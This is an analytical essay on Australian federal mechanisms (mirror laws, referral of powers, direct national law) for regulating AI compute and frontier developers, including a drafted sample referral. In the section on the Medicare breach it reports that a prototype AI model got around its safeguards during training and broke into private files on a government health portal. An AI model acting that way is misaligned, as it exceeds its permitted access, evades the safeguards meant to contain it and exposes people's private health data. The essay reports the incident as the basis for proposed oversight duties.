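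Safe Work Australia issued national guidance on AI at work in July 2026, as FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported. An employer that uses the same scheduling software in Sydney and Brisbane has a general duty to protect workers in both cities, but only New South Wales has enacted a specific duty about the software. The state could still return to uniformity, because its minister must review the new provisions if Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject. Such laws may follow, since the national review's final report, released in October 2026, proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's main union federation.

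### What official reviews found

Marie Boland, an independent reviewer, completed the first national review of the model laws in December 2018. She found that they were largely operating as intended and that governments had largely achieved harmonisation, but warned that it would last only if every jurisdiction stayed committed. Boland now heads Safe Work Australia, whose 2025 discussion paper describes the variations between jurisdictions as "now extensive" and notes that Western Australia changed even the Act's statement of purpose. Governments periodically amended their laws without telling Safe Work Australia, and often altered nationally agreed amendments when they enacted them.

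Tracking the differences is itself difficult. Safe Work Australia publishes a table comparing the Acts, but it last amended the table in June 2025 and does not update it regularly. American states passing similar AI statutes lack even an official model to compare them with.

Enforcement varied from early on. The academics Bluff and Johnstone studied the regulators in 2014 and 2015 and found "considerable diversity" in workplace inspection and enforcement. Most of the copies were then only two or three years old, so the later amendments cannot explain this. The researchers pointed to differences in resources, inspector training and approaches to prosecution. The common enforcement policy did little to prevent such differences because it sets out principles and leaves each regulator to decide how to apply them.

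Regulators dispute part of this criticism. They told Safe Work Australia that they follow the policy's risk-based approach, and that apparent inconsistencies may reflect the need to balance local priorities. In the latest consultations, unions and businesses both complained of selective enforcement. Unions thought regulators were reluctant to pursue government bodies, while small business representatives thought regulators singled out small businesses because they were easy to prosecute. National data confirm that jurisdictions differ in how much of their work is preventive, but do not show why.

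Partial uniformity still seems to have been worthwhile. Safe Work Australia cites a 2021 study by Bilgrami and colleagues, which found that harmonisation reduced workers' compensation claims by 0.9 percentage points in the states that adopted it, with a stronger effect in construction. In a 2015 survey, safety chiefs at 37 large companies also reported fewer injuries and a lighter regulatory burden, though large companies had the most to gain from common rules.

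### Why the copies drift apart

Drift occurs mainly because each parliament amends its copy alone, usually for local reasons. Queensland reviewed its safety regime in 2017 after the deaths at Dreamworld and at a Brisbane worksite. New South Wales made rules for food delivery platforms in 2022, after several riders died in 2020. A minister who has to answer to bereaved families has strong reasons to act without waiting for eight other governments. States also schedule their own reviews. Hall & Wilcox's *Will WA’s Work Health and Safety laws achieve greater harmony* notes that Western Australia's first five-yearly review was running alongside the national one.

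The national process can take years. Boland delivered her recommendations in December 2018, but ministers did not settle their response until May 2021, according to Safe Work Australia. The new penalties she recommended entered the model law in July 2023, and two years later most jurisdictions had still not adopted them in full. Some regulators told the latest review that these delays were a significant reason for local variations. Those variations probably cause further delays, because negotiators then have more versions of the law to reconcile.

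The model law can also change without the jurisdictions changing their own Acts. In 2016 an amendment to the model law required union officials to give notice before entering a workplace. The jurisdictions never enacted it, and another amendment restored the earlier wording in 2022. Queensland then reintroduced a 24-hour notice requirement in 2025, after a change of government.

Court rulings can also cause states' versions of a model law to diverge. In a 2024 case about silica dust, *Prime Marble & Granite v SafeWork NSW*, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that the two-year limit for bringing a prosecution ran from when the regulator received an air monitoring report showing dangerous dust levels, rather than from the discovery of workers' deaths three years later. In response, the state's parliament amended its law in June 2025 to allow late prosecutions where a court finds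 them to be in the interests of justice. Australia's High Court expects state appeal courts to follow one another's readings of uniform laws unless a reading is plainly wrong, but this helps keep the law consistent only while the states use the same wording, which New South Wales changed with its amendment.

Even if the Acts were identical, each government would still control its own regulator's budget and structure. New South Wales made its regulator a standalone agency in July 2025, while several other jurisdictions keep theirs inside a department. Some regulators acknowledged in the consultations that limited resources delay their response to changes in the law and could hinder preventive inspections.

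### Hill on uniformity and sovereignty

In *Avoiding a 'Catch 22'*, Hill argues that a state does not have to choose between uniform law and control of its own law. The title comes from a 2010 hearing on a consumer protection bill, where a Western Australian official told a parliamentary committee that a state did have to choose. When a state exercises its sovereignty, he said, "you will lose uniformity".

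Hill's argument starts from the difficulty of defining an encroachment on sovereignty in the abstract. In one hearing, an official saw no encroachment in an arrangement that let the national parliament change a bill without any input from Western Australia's. Hill thought this was a clear case of one. She therefore defines encroachment by the practices that cause it. Besides templates that another parliament can amend, they include:

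- deadlines or financial pressure that leave members too little time to examine a bill
- a lack of information about what governments negotiated
- "Henry VIII clauses", which let ministers amend an Act by regulation
- skeletal Acts that leave the substance for later
- the absence of any provision for review.

Hill argues that if governments avoid these practices, they can have uniform laws without undermining state parliaments. The safety Acts support her on adoption, since eight parliaments passed versions of the model without giving up any power. They support her less on what happens afterwards, because a parliament that keeps full control of its Act can also amend it. Nearly all the drift from the model came from parliaments properly using that power, so the official was closer to the truth on this point than Hill allows.

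The safety scheme followed only half of the advice in Hill's statistical study, which was to bring in most jurisdictions and fund a national regulator. Eight of the nine jurisdictions joined, but Safe Work Australia, which all the governments fund, can only write policy and has no power to inspect workplaces or prosecute anyone. The drift fits Hill's finding, although one scheme is not enough to show that a national inspectorate would have prevented it.

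Timing also matters. Hill calls the kind of political opening that lets laws start out uniform an "open policy window". Australia's gun laws show that governments can achieve a lot during such a window but still have much work to do afterwards.

### The National Firearms Agreement

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's police ministers agreed to ban most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, to register every firearm and to require gun owners to show a genuine reason for having one. The states control gun possession, so each state and territory had to pass its own laws to carry out the agreement. They moved much faster than in workplace safety, but the results were uneven. Researchers Philip Alpers and Amélie Rossetti audited the laws in 2017 and concluded that no state or territory had ever fully complied.

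Another attack, the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, led national and state leaders to update the agreement. They signed the new version eight months later, on 26 August 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). Each state's parliament still has to enact any new terms that go beyond the state's existing law.

Gun control has an advantage over workplace safety because the national government controls imports and can keep a banned weapon out of the country even if a state's law is weak. It could restrict AI chips the same way, since Australia would have to import most of them. But import controls would not help with chips already in the country or reveal what their owners were using them for.

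### What mirror law could do for compute

Mirror law transfers no power, so a wary state can accept it more easily than a referral. Each parliament can debate the rule and vote on it, which largely answers the democratic objection to templates. The scheme can also start before every jurisdiction has joined, as the safety laws did with five.

Mirror law also has a legal advantage in enforcement, because state inspectors investigate breaches of state law and state courts hear the cases. In the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar, this would have kept the case against the Cedar operator out of the national court, which had no power to hear it.

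These strengths suit site duties best, since an inspector from the same state can visit the building and order repairs to a cooling system. Mirror laws would work less well for developer duties. Separate inspectorates make some sense for workplace safety because each regulator oversees many thousands of businesses. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and up to nine regulators would each have to hire people who can evaluate a model, probably from the same small pool of experts. A regulator without such staff might have valid powers over a developer but no practical way to use them.

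The safety Acts could not easily fill the gap. Their main duty protects workers and other people from risks created by a business's work, so a lawyer might argue that it covers a dangerous model. But workplace regulators have asked for clearer limits on when they should investigate harm to people who are not workers. Participants in the review also worried that governments were using the Acts to address problems with only a weak link to work.

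Governments could slow the drift between jurisdictions' versions of a compute law by publishing every variation in a register, an idea raised in the consultations, or by copying New South Wales's duty to review a local rule once a national one exists. Neither would stop a parliament determined to pass different rules. Some participants in the review wanted to go further and have the states refer their powers over workplace safety to the Commonwealth.

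## Referral of powers: Australia's Corporations Act 2001

Australia's states have already made a referral of this kind for company law. Since July 2001 one national statute, the Corporations Act 2001, has governed the formation and management of companies throughout the country. Australia's governments had first tried a direct national law in 1989 and a template law in 1991, but the High Court, the country's highest court, found serious faults in both. The faults in the template law are more relevant to compute rules because they concerned the national courts and officials that governments had chosen to enforce it.

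### The Incorporation Case

For most of the twentieth century, the states regulated companies. They and the national government later ran a cooperative scheme based on near-identical codes, but the collapse of several large companies in the 1980s exposed the scheme's weaknesses. The national parliament responded with the Corporations Act 1989, relying on the corporations power in section 51(xx) of the Constitution, which covers foreign corporations and "trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth".

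New South Wales, South Australia and Western Australia challenged the Act, and on 8 February 1990 they won by six judges to one. *Section 51 (xx)* (Carney 1990) explains that the result depended on the word "formed". The majority thought it limited the power to corporations that already exist, so the national parliament could regulate a company but not create one. They noted that the Constitution's banking power includes the words "the incorporation of banks", but the corporations power has no similar words. Justice Deane, who dissented, thought the phrase containing "formed" only distinguished local companies from foreign ones. He compared the corporations power to the power over lighthouses, which includes the power to build them. Carney found the majority's judgment less convincing because it did not explain why Deane's reading was wrong.

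The judgment invalidated the parts of the Act that provided for registering new companies and barred people from forming trading companies under state law. The Act had not yet come into force, and without those parts it could not work as a complete company law. The national parliament could still regulate the conduct of existing companies, so a direct national law on AI remains possible.

### A template law with national enforcers

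National, state and Northern Territory ministers agreed on a template law at Alice Springs in June 1990. The national parliament has full power to legislate for the Australian Capital Territory, so it enacted a complete company law for that territory alone. The states and the Northern Territory then applied that text as their own law. The scheme resembled the one for electricity, except that the national parliament controlled the template.

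Ministers also wanted these separate laws to work as if they were a single national law. The Australian Securities Commission, a national agency, would investigate breaches, and the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions would prosecute offenders. The Federal Court could hear company cases under cross-vesting, a wider arrangement that let Australian courts exercise one another's powers. Each state's Act treated an offence against its company law as if it were an offence against national law. Where an Act gave a power to a national official, it also barred state officials from using that power.

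This arrangement ran from 1991 to 2001. For most of that time it gave Australia a uniform company law with national enforcement, but it depended on national institutions being able to act under state law.

### Re Wakim and Hughes

In *Re Wakim; Ex parte McNally* (1999), the High Court of Australia ended the Federal Court's role in hearing matters arising under state law. The High Court later summarised the case as holding that neither the national parliament nor a state parliament, "alone or in combination", could give state judicial power to a federal court. This was because Chapter III of the Constitution sets out what federal courts may hear, and governments cannot add to it by agreement. The decision, again by six to one, struck down part of a scheme that had operated since 1988, according to the Queensland Parliamentary Library's *Jurisdictional Cross-Vesting in the Light of Re Wakim*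 (1999).

The ruling took most company cases away from the Federal Court because the company law in each state was state law. The operator in Cedar that concealed a training run escaped the national court for the same reason. State courts could still hear the Australian cases. Governments also had to deal with past cases, and several states passed Acts to remedy some of the ruling's effects.

National prosecutors also faced difficulties. Graeme Hill's *R v Hughes and the Future of Co-Operative Legislative Schemes* (2000) recounts two cases about offences under the codes of the 1980s. The High Court held in both that the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions could not appeal against sentences, because the laws behind the older scheme had not given the Director that power.

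A third case tested whether the Director could prosecute under the template law. Craig Hughes and Noel Bell faced charges in Western Australia of illegally offering investments. According to the prosecution, Bell raised A$300,000 from local investors, who expected to double their money in 90 days through a deal in the United States. They got back only what they had put in, and not until late 1994. Hughes argued that a national prosecutor had no authority to prosecute him for a state offence.

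Hughes lost in the High Court of Australia, but the judgment in *The Queen v Hughes* (3 May 2000) still damaged the company law scheme. The judges held that a state could not give functions to a national official on its own authority. The national parliament could permit its officials to accept extra functions from a state. But to require them to use powers that adversely affected people's rights, it needed a law supported by one of its own constitutional powers. The scheme had imposed duties of this kind. Hughes's prosecution was still valid because his deal involved investments in the United States, and the national parliament has power over overseas trade and external affairs.

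A purely local scheme run by someone who was not a company might have had no such support. The judges suggested that the corporations power would cover "perhaps the very great majority" of the offences, so the number of prosecutions at risk may have been small. But defendants could now challenge any prosecution whose constitutional support was doubtful, and state prosecutors might not have been able to take over, because the states' own Acts had excluded them. Justice Kirby wrote that the company law would be "no more than a pious aspiration" without enforcement.

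The Australian Treasury's *High Courts Decision in the Queen v Hughes* (2000), a ministerial statement issued the next day, warned of "serious doubts" about future prosecutions and described a referral as the only way to secure a national system. National officials had put a proposal to the states the week before, so *Hughes* added urgency to a plan that *Re Wakim* had made attractive.

These judgments would also apply to a template law for compute. A state can validly enact a rule on reporting training runs, but if a national inspectorate must enforce it, the national parliament needs a power that supports each coercive duty. The inspectorate would also have to sue in a state court.

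### How section 51(xxxvii) works

Section 51(xxxvii) of the Constitution lets the national parliament legislate on matters that one or more state parliaments have referred to it. This avoids both problems, because a law made under the section is national law. *Referring Legislative Matters to the Commonwealth*, by Ledda, who formerly helped run the office that drafts New South Wales's legislation, explains the rules the High Court has drawn from the section.

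Only a state parliament can refer a matter, and it must do so by statute. The resulting law extends only to the states that referred the matter and to any that "afterwards adopt the law". The national parliament needs no referral for the territories because it can already legislate for them. Canada's constitution bars transfers of this kind between legislatures.

A referring state keeps its own power over the subject, but section 109 of the Constitution makes national law prevail over conflicting state law. National law may therefore unintentionally override a state's existing laws. The Corporations Act reduces this risk by letting a state declare that parts of the Act do not apply to a particular matter, or that a particular state provision overrides them.

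A state that misses the start or chooses to wait can adopt the national law later, as Western Australia often does. Its parliament passes an Act adopting the national law as it stands on a particular date, and also refers enough power for later amendments to apply. In Ledda's view, the state must adopt the whole law or none of it. If it could leave out clauses it disliked, it would end up with its own version, as happened with the workplace safety Acts.

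Referrals differ in how much they hand over:

- A subject referral names a topic and leaves the national parliament to write the law. In 1952 Tasmania referred "the matter of air transport" with almost no further detail.
- A text referral covers a particular bill, which the national parliament can enact with only minor changes.
- An amendment referral names a topic too, but the national parliament can use it only to amend the Act that came from the text referral.

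States now usually combine a text referral with an amendment referral, because the national parliament might later have no power to amend a law made under a text referral alone. Under a subject referral alone, the states would have to trust the national parliament with a law they had not seen.

### The 2001 referral and its expiry dates

All six states referred company law in 2001. New South Wales' *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001* has only nine sections, because the two national bills it covers were tabled in parliament as separate documents. It allows the national parliament to enact them "in the terms, or substantially in the terms" of the tabled text. It also refers the formation of corporations, corporate regulation, and financial products and services, but only so that the national parliament can make express amendments to the resulting Acts. In a separate clause, the state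 declares that it does not intend the amendment power to support laws mainly about industrial relations.

The referral expires unless the state renews it. New South Wales set the first expiry for five years after the national legislation began, and Western Australia's *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001* sets the same period. The state's governor, acting on the government's advice, can extend the referral by proclamation without a vote in parliament. New South Wales has done so four times, most recently through its *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Proclamation 2021*, which moved the date to 15 July 2031. The state published it on 2 July 2021, 13 days before the referral would have lapsed.

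New South Wales can also end the referral early with at least six months' notice, and can cancel the notice before it takes effect. It can instead end only the amendment referral. The national Act would then stay in force in the state as it stood, but the national parliament could no longer use referred power to change it there. This protects the state against amendments it dislikes but somewhat reduces uniformity. Some later national Acts are stricter. Under the business names Act, for example, a state that ends its amendment referral is no longer part of the scheme, subject to certain conditions.

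The High Court has confirmed that a referral can last for a limited period and that a state can authorise its governor to end it. It has not settled whether a state can revoke a referral that has no end date. One argument against revocation is that a state Act revoking the referral would conflict with the national law built on it, and so would have no effect under section 109. Ledda rejects this because the national law exists only because of the referral. He adds that parliaments can generally repeal their own Acts, and that the Constitution uses "refer" for matters but "surrender" for territory. His argument is more persuasive, but a careful state would still include an expiry date and a power to terminate in its referral.

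Once a referral ends, the national law can create no new obligations in that state unless another national power supports it. Commentators disagree about whether the law would still apply to unfinished cases, such as an investigation into a company that broke the law a month before the referral ended. Ledda recommends that the national Act expressly preserve such cases, ideally with a small referral that outlasts the main one.

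### How fast the referral took effect

National officials proposed the referral in late April 2000, and the bills were before state parliaments by March 2001, so agreement and drafting took at most 11 months. The national Act commenced everywhere about four months later, on 15 July 2001. Queensland's *Corporations (Commonwealth Powers) Act 2001* was in place by 29 June, about two weeks before the deadline. Amendments since commencement have not required state parliaments to act, so each has taken as long as the national parliament needs to pass an ordinary bill, plus any time governments spend consulting one another.

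The new Act came 14 months after the *Hughes* judgment and replaced a scheme that had lasted about ten years. That was fast for a law covering every company in the country, and much faster than the decade Western Australia took to adopt the model safety Act. But a referral on compute would probably be slower. In 2000 governments already had a working company law to copy into the new bills, and every state risked losing effective enforcement if it held out. A compute scheme would have no existing law to copy and perhaps no crisis to make agreement urgent. Even if the referral took only 14 months, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre would quadruple in that time at the rate Epoch AI measured.

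The template law had also contained its flaw since 1991, but the High Court did not decisively test it for about nine years, until the defendant in *Hughes* had a reason to challenge the prosecutor. A compute rule would affect so few companies that its first serious test might come during an urgent dispute over a single training run.

The referral produced more uniform law than a template or mirror law would have. Australia has one text, which courts read with one Interpretation Act. A national regulator enforces it under national law, so Chapter III no longer keeps cases under the Act out of the Federal Court. The law can still vary, mainly because states can exclude matters from the Act, but a state must do so openly, by a declaration under its own law.

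### Can parliaments amend a referred text?

A text referral makes it risky for the national parliament to amend the bill. The states have referred a particular text, and if senators change it substantially, the referral may no longer cover it.

In March 2011, the Australian government wanted a national regulator for vocational training colleges, and New South Wales had referred the text of the necessary bills. According to *Uniform legislation*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, the government argued that senators could not amend the bills because any change to the text would cause the whole agreement to fail. Several senators objected that they were being presented with a fait accompli. The committee responsible for education wanted some provisions changed, but recommended that parliament pass the bills first and amend them afterwards.

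The chairs of Australia's scrutiny committees had already complained in 1995 that there was "effectively no parliamentary scrutiny of national scheme legislation". They meant uniform laws of every kind, but a text referral is an especially clear example because the limit on amendments is partly a matter of constitutional power. A minister can use that limit to avoid changes that are merely inconvenient.

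The government's argument in 2011 may also have gone too far. Referral Acts commonly include the words "substantially in the terms" so that the national parliament can make minor adjustments. Those words would not cover a new policy, but they should allow senators to fix an unclear definition. Larger changes can follow through the amendment referral, as the education committee proposed. Passing a law and correcting it later is a poor way to legislate, though, especially if the law creates criminal offences that apply in the meantime.

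Publishing the bill earlier would help more. The Senate committee recommended that governments send it exposure drafts (drafts released for comment before a bill is introduced), along with any agreement behind them. Another committee wanted national committees to examine the draft before any state parliament received it. If governments refused, the Senate could delay the bill. Publishing compute rules early would add weeks or months at the start, but parliamentarians and technical experts could find mistakes while governments could still correct them. A threshold that counts the wrong computing would be much harder to fix once several states had referred it.

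State parliaments, by contrast, can examine the initial bill closely, since nothing happens until they refer it, but they have no vote on later amendments. Nicolas Moses, a critic Ledda discusses, thinks governments should use referrals only as a last resort because they centralise power and make state politicians less accountable. Ledda replies that *Re Wakim* and *Hughes* leave no other secure way to run a cooperative scheme through national courts and officials. That answer is good where a scheme needs those institutions, but weaker for site duties, which state inspectors and courts could enforce by themselves.

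Governments have tried to give states more control over amendments. In 1992, a scheme was set up for jurisdictions to recognise one another's standards for goods and occupations. The national parliament could amend the scheme's Act only in terms approved by a designated official from each participating jurisdiction, such as the governor of a state. Ledda doubts that this was valid, because a state parliament, not an official, must define the scope of a referral. When New South Wales referred further matters for the scheme in 2021, it named their subjects instead. A political agreement to consult the states before amending avoids this problem, but no court could enforce it.

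### When some states refuse to refer

Some states also stayed out of the referral for vocational training. Victoria and Western Australia kept their own regulators. Colleges in those two states still came under the national regulator if they taught students in other states or enrolled students from overseas, because the national parliament could rely on other powers. A Melbourne college that taught only local students remained under Victorian law, while a similar college in Sydney came under the national regulator.

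A referral can begin without every state, but in states that have not joined, the scheme can cover only what the national parliament can regulate under its own powers. A national scheme for confiscating the proceeds of crime began with only New South Wales, and South Australia joined three years later. The national law on loans secured by personal property expressly uses other national powers to cover states outside the referral, though Ledda describes those powers as a "patchwork" that might not support the whole Act.

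Most large developers and data centre operators are companies, so the gaps in compute rules might be fairly small, but they could still matter. A state university or government agency running its own cluster might not count as a trading or financial corporation, and a state could refuse to refer its powers because it wanted to attract such projects.

### A sample referral for large training runs

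Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have a constitution with a clause like section 51(xxxvii). Alder and Birch agree with the national government on a Training Run Reporting Bill, while Cedar decides to wait. The bill contains the rule that companies will have to follow, and its definitions do most of the work:

- A "training run" is all the connected computing used to create or modify one model, wherever it takes place.
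- A "reportable run" is a training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations in total.
- The "developer" is the company that decides what model to train, and the "operator" is the company that controls the chips.

The developer must report a run within seven days of passing the threshold. The operator must record which customers used its chips and for how long, and give the records to a national inspector on request. Because these duties are separate, a landlord who supplies only space and power does not have to report computing it cannot see.

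The national law also covers the developer that divided 3 × 10²⁶ operations equally among the three states, because the law's definition of a training run includes the operations in all three. Even if a court refused to count those in Cedar, the 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Alder and Birch would be enough for the law to apply.

Alder's referral Act is a separate and much shorter document. The table outlines its main clauses, which are adapted from New South Wales's 2001 Act and Ledda's suggestions.

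| Clause | Draft in outline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabled text | "Tabled text" means the Training Run Reporting Bill tabled in Alder's parliament with this Act. | Fixes exactly which bill Alder has agreed to |
| 2. Text referral | Alder refers the matters in the tabled text, but only for enactment in those terms or substantially those terms. | Lets the national parliament pass the bill and correct small mistakes |
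| 3. Amendment referral | Alder refers the reporting and verification of computing used to train AI models, but only for express amendments to the resulting Act. | Allows updates without another state Act, and keeps them where Alder can see them |
| 4. Exclusions | Clause 3 does not cover licences to train a model, or the planning, water supply or grid connection of data centres. | Stops a reporting law from growing into a licensing or planning law |
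| 5. Other powers | The referrals operate only where the national parliament has no other power over the matter. | Fills gaps without restricting existing national powers |
| 6. Expiry | The referrals end five years after the national Act begins, unless the governor proclaims a later date. | Makes Alder's government reconsider the scheme regularly |
| 7. Early termination | The governor may end both referrals, or clause 3 alone, with six months' notice. | Gives Alder a way out, and gives companies and regulators time to prepare |
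| 8. Unfinished cases | After termination, Alder continues to refer the investigation and punishment of earlier breaches. | Prevents a company from escaping because the referral ended |

Clause 3 is the hardest to draft. It would plainly allow the national parliament to lower the threshold later to 5 × 10²⁵ operations or shorten the deadline to three days. But it would not cover a duty to report unusually large amounts of inference, because inference runs a model that has already been trained. To impose that duty, the national parliament would have to find another power or ask each state for a new referral. Alder could avoid this by referring computing used "to train or run" AI models, even though the first version of the Act covers only training. The law would then be easier to update, but Alder would give up power over a much larger part of the industry.

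Clause 4 carries some legal risk. A state can limit the matter it refers, but lawyers have questioned whether it can limit what the national parliament does with that matter. Ledda thinks such exclusions are valid, because a state that can refer a single bill should also be able to refer a subject with exceptions. Even if clause 4 is valid, it would not prevent every national licensing law, because clause 5 leaves the national parliament all its other powers, which it could use to require licences if they were broad enough.

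If the computing used in frontier training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during the five-year referral. Smaller developers' runs would grow too, and a threshold meant for a handful of companies might end up covering many. Parliament would probably need to amend the Act several times, so if Alder ended clause 3 early, its version of the Act would soon be out of date.

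Cedar can join two years later by adopting the national Act as it then stands, including any changes made since the start, and making its own amendment referral. It could not exempt sites already under construction, which Birch was able to do under the mirror law. From the day Cedar joined, national inspectors could enter its data centres and sue their operators in the national court.

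## A direct national law: Australia's 2026 plan for AI standards

The High Court's 1990 decision on company law stopped the national parliament from creating companies but left it free to regulate their conduct. In 2026 the Australian government announced that it would regulate AI through direct national law, which rests on the national parliament's existing powers and does not need the states' consent. The law would cover large data centres and the companies that develop frontier models. Parliament has not passed any part of it, and the government does not intend to legislate until early 2027.

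### From voluntary expectations to a planned law

The plan grew in stages during the year, and none of the steps so far has created a binding duty.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The national government publishes its expectations of data centre developers | Voluntary |
| 15 July | The Prime Minister announces mandatory standards | Announced |
| 26 August | National Cabinet supports the standards after a concession on energy | Political agreement |
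| September | The Prime Minister's department publishes a consultation paper | Proposal open to comment |
| 10 November | The Prime Minister announces duties for frontier developers and a regulator | Announced |
| November | A parliamentary committee publishes its final report on AI | Recommendations |
| Early 2027 | The government plans to legislate | Not yet enacted |

The March expectations had little force. According to ACS, the government said it would use them to prioritise proposals that used renewable energy and did not push up power prices. A developer that ignored them risked losing that priority but broke no law.

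On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to turn the expectations into legal duties. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, called the result "Australian Standards for AI". Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, and use energy and water as efficiently as possible, according to Computer Weekly. Albanese argued that clearer rules and faster approvals would attract foreign investors. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

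PM&C's consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026) separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. The data centre requirements cover energy, water, costs to consumers, community engagement and skills. The training conditions cover security and safety, investment in local research, and support for people in the creative and media industries. The paper's reported size tiers, 30 MW and 100 MW, match those in the AEMC's draft connection standards, which would make it easier for a company to follow both.

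### What Queensland and the Northern Territory won

The energy standard was the most disputed part of the plan because the government wanted data centres to run on renewable power. Queensland and the Northern Territory had already opposed similar rule changes when energy ministers met in July. Both wanted developers to be able to use fossil fuels. "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra," Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, told his parliament.

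On 25 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that energy minister Chris Bowen had signalled national legislation whether or not the states agreed. National Cabinet, the meeting of the Prime Minister with state and territory leaders, took up the dispute the next day. There, Albanese accepted a "flexible" position under which the national rules would not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to require renewables. South Australia's premier said the leaders had still agreed that renewables would be the main source of power for future data centres, according to SBS News' *Australia wants more data centres* (2026).

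The Prime Minister's communiqué includes neither point. It commits the governments to develop "consistent mandatory standards" for energy, water and land use, so the concession's meaning will depend on how the government drafts the bill. Clayton Utz expects that large operators will still have to add at least as much energy to the grid as they draw from it. In Queensland, a developer might be able to do that with a new gas plant.

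Drafting the concession could be awkward. Albanese said he did not want "eight different systems operating around the country", and a clause that exempted Queensland by name could invite a challenge under section 99 of the Constitution, which forbids national laws of trade, commerce or revenue to prefer one state over another. A safer clause would exempt any state whose own law lets data centres choose their energy source. In *Fortescue Metals Group v Commonwealth* (2013), the High Court upheld a national mining tax that credited companies for the royalties they paid to states, even though royalty rates differed between states.

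### The Medicare breach and the November announcement

The plan for developers became much more detailed after an AI model broke into a government website. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training while seeking access to an Australian health statistics portal, and breached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* identifies the portal as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day.

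The government commissioned a rapid review that month. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. The review recommended that the government consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that the developer did not intend. It also recommended considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Accepting that recommendation does not commit the government to introducing the penalties.

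Albanese went further on reporting the same day, in a release titled *New Australian AI safety and security protections*. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for AI companies:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce the major risks of their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
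- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could pursue significant penalties. Xinhua reported that the planned legislation would create the regulator, although So describes it as already established. Until that legislation is in force, a company that hid a similar breach might violate other laws, but not any of these six duties.

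The security duty would suit a case like the Medicare breach because it applies during development, whereas a law limited to released models would have missed a prototype in training. The notification duty needs more work, since the government has promised "rapid" reporting but hasn't published a deadline or said when the reporting period starts. If the period starts when a developer discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring could lawfully report it months after it happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online without permission. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

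Kwon was speaking to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses of parliament resolved to establish on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). In October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

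The committee's final report, published in November, made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the final report supported national standards for data centres and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. The committee also wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

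Senator David Pocock, an independent, wrote a 69-page dissent. According to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he called for a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, and wanted those rules to cover sites already operating or under construction. State and local governments give most of these approvals, so a national pause would need their cooperation or a law that overrode them.

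### The corporations power after Work Choices

The corporations power is the obvious basis for a national AI law. Its modern reach comes mainly from a dispute about workplace law. In 2005 the national parliament passed the Work Choices Act, which replaced much of the states' industrial relations law with one system for companies. Several states and unions challenged the Act in the High Court and lost, five judges to two, in November 2006.

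The majority held that the power let parliament regulate a company's activities, functions, relationships and business, and the conduct of the people through whom it acts. It rejected the challengers' arguments that the power covered only a company's dealings with outsiders, or only matters connected to its character as a trading, financial or foreign company. Justices Kirby and Callinan dissented, warning that the decision would let the national parliament take over many subjects that the Constitution had left to the states.

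That concern is reasonable, but the majority's reading is the law, and it makes an AI statute much easier to defend. Parliament does not need a constitutional power over "artificial intelligence" or "data centres" if it regulates companies. The corporations power covers foreign corporations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and local companies with substantial trading or financial activities. It does not directly cover individuals, state government departments or most partnerships.

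### Testing the developer duties

The duties to maintain security controls and reduce risks are the easiest to justify because they govern how a company runs its own business, as the Work Choices Act did. The duty to publish a safety framework resembles the disclosure rules that companies already follow under national law.

Incident notification has the same support, and two other powers add to it. Section 51(v) covers postal, telephone and "other like services", which probably include internet services, and the external affairs power lets parliament regulate conduct outside Australia. The external affairs power matters because a developer may be training its model in Texas when the model breaks into a server in Canberra. But the announced duties would apply only to frontier companies "operating in Australia", so a developer with no Australian business could fall outside the law. Even if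 the law covered it, an Australian regulator would struggle to collect a fine from it.

The corporations power also covers independent assessment, since parliament can require a company to give assessors access to its model. Carrying out the assessment would be harder than authorising it if the company keeps the model overseas, because assessors would have to rely on access the company controls and could not easily tell whether they were seeing the version its own staff used.

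Adapting to new rules is more a way to update the other five duties than a separate duty. Parliament can pass an Act that sets out the main obligations and let a minister or the regulator write detailed standards, which either house can usually disallow. This would be much faster than the workplace safety scheme, where up to nine parliaments had to act. But the standards could not go beyond what the Act and the Constitution allow.

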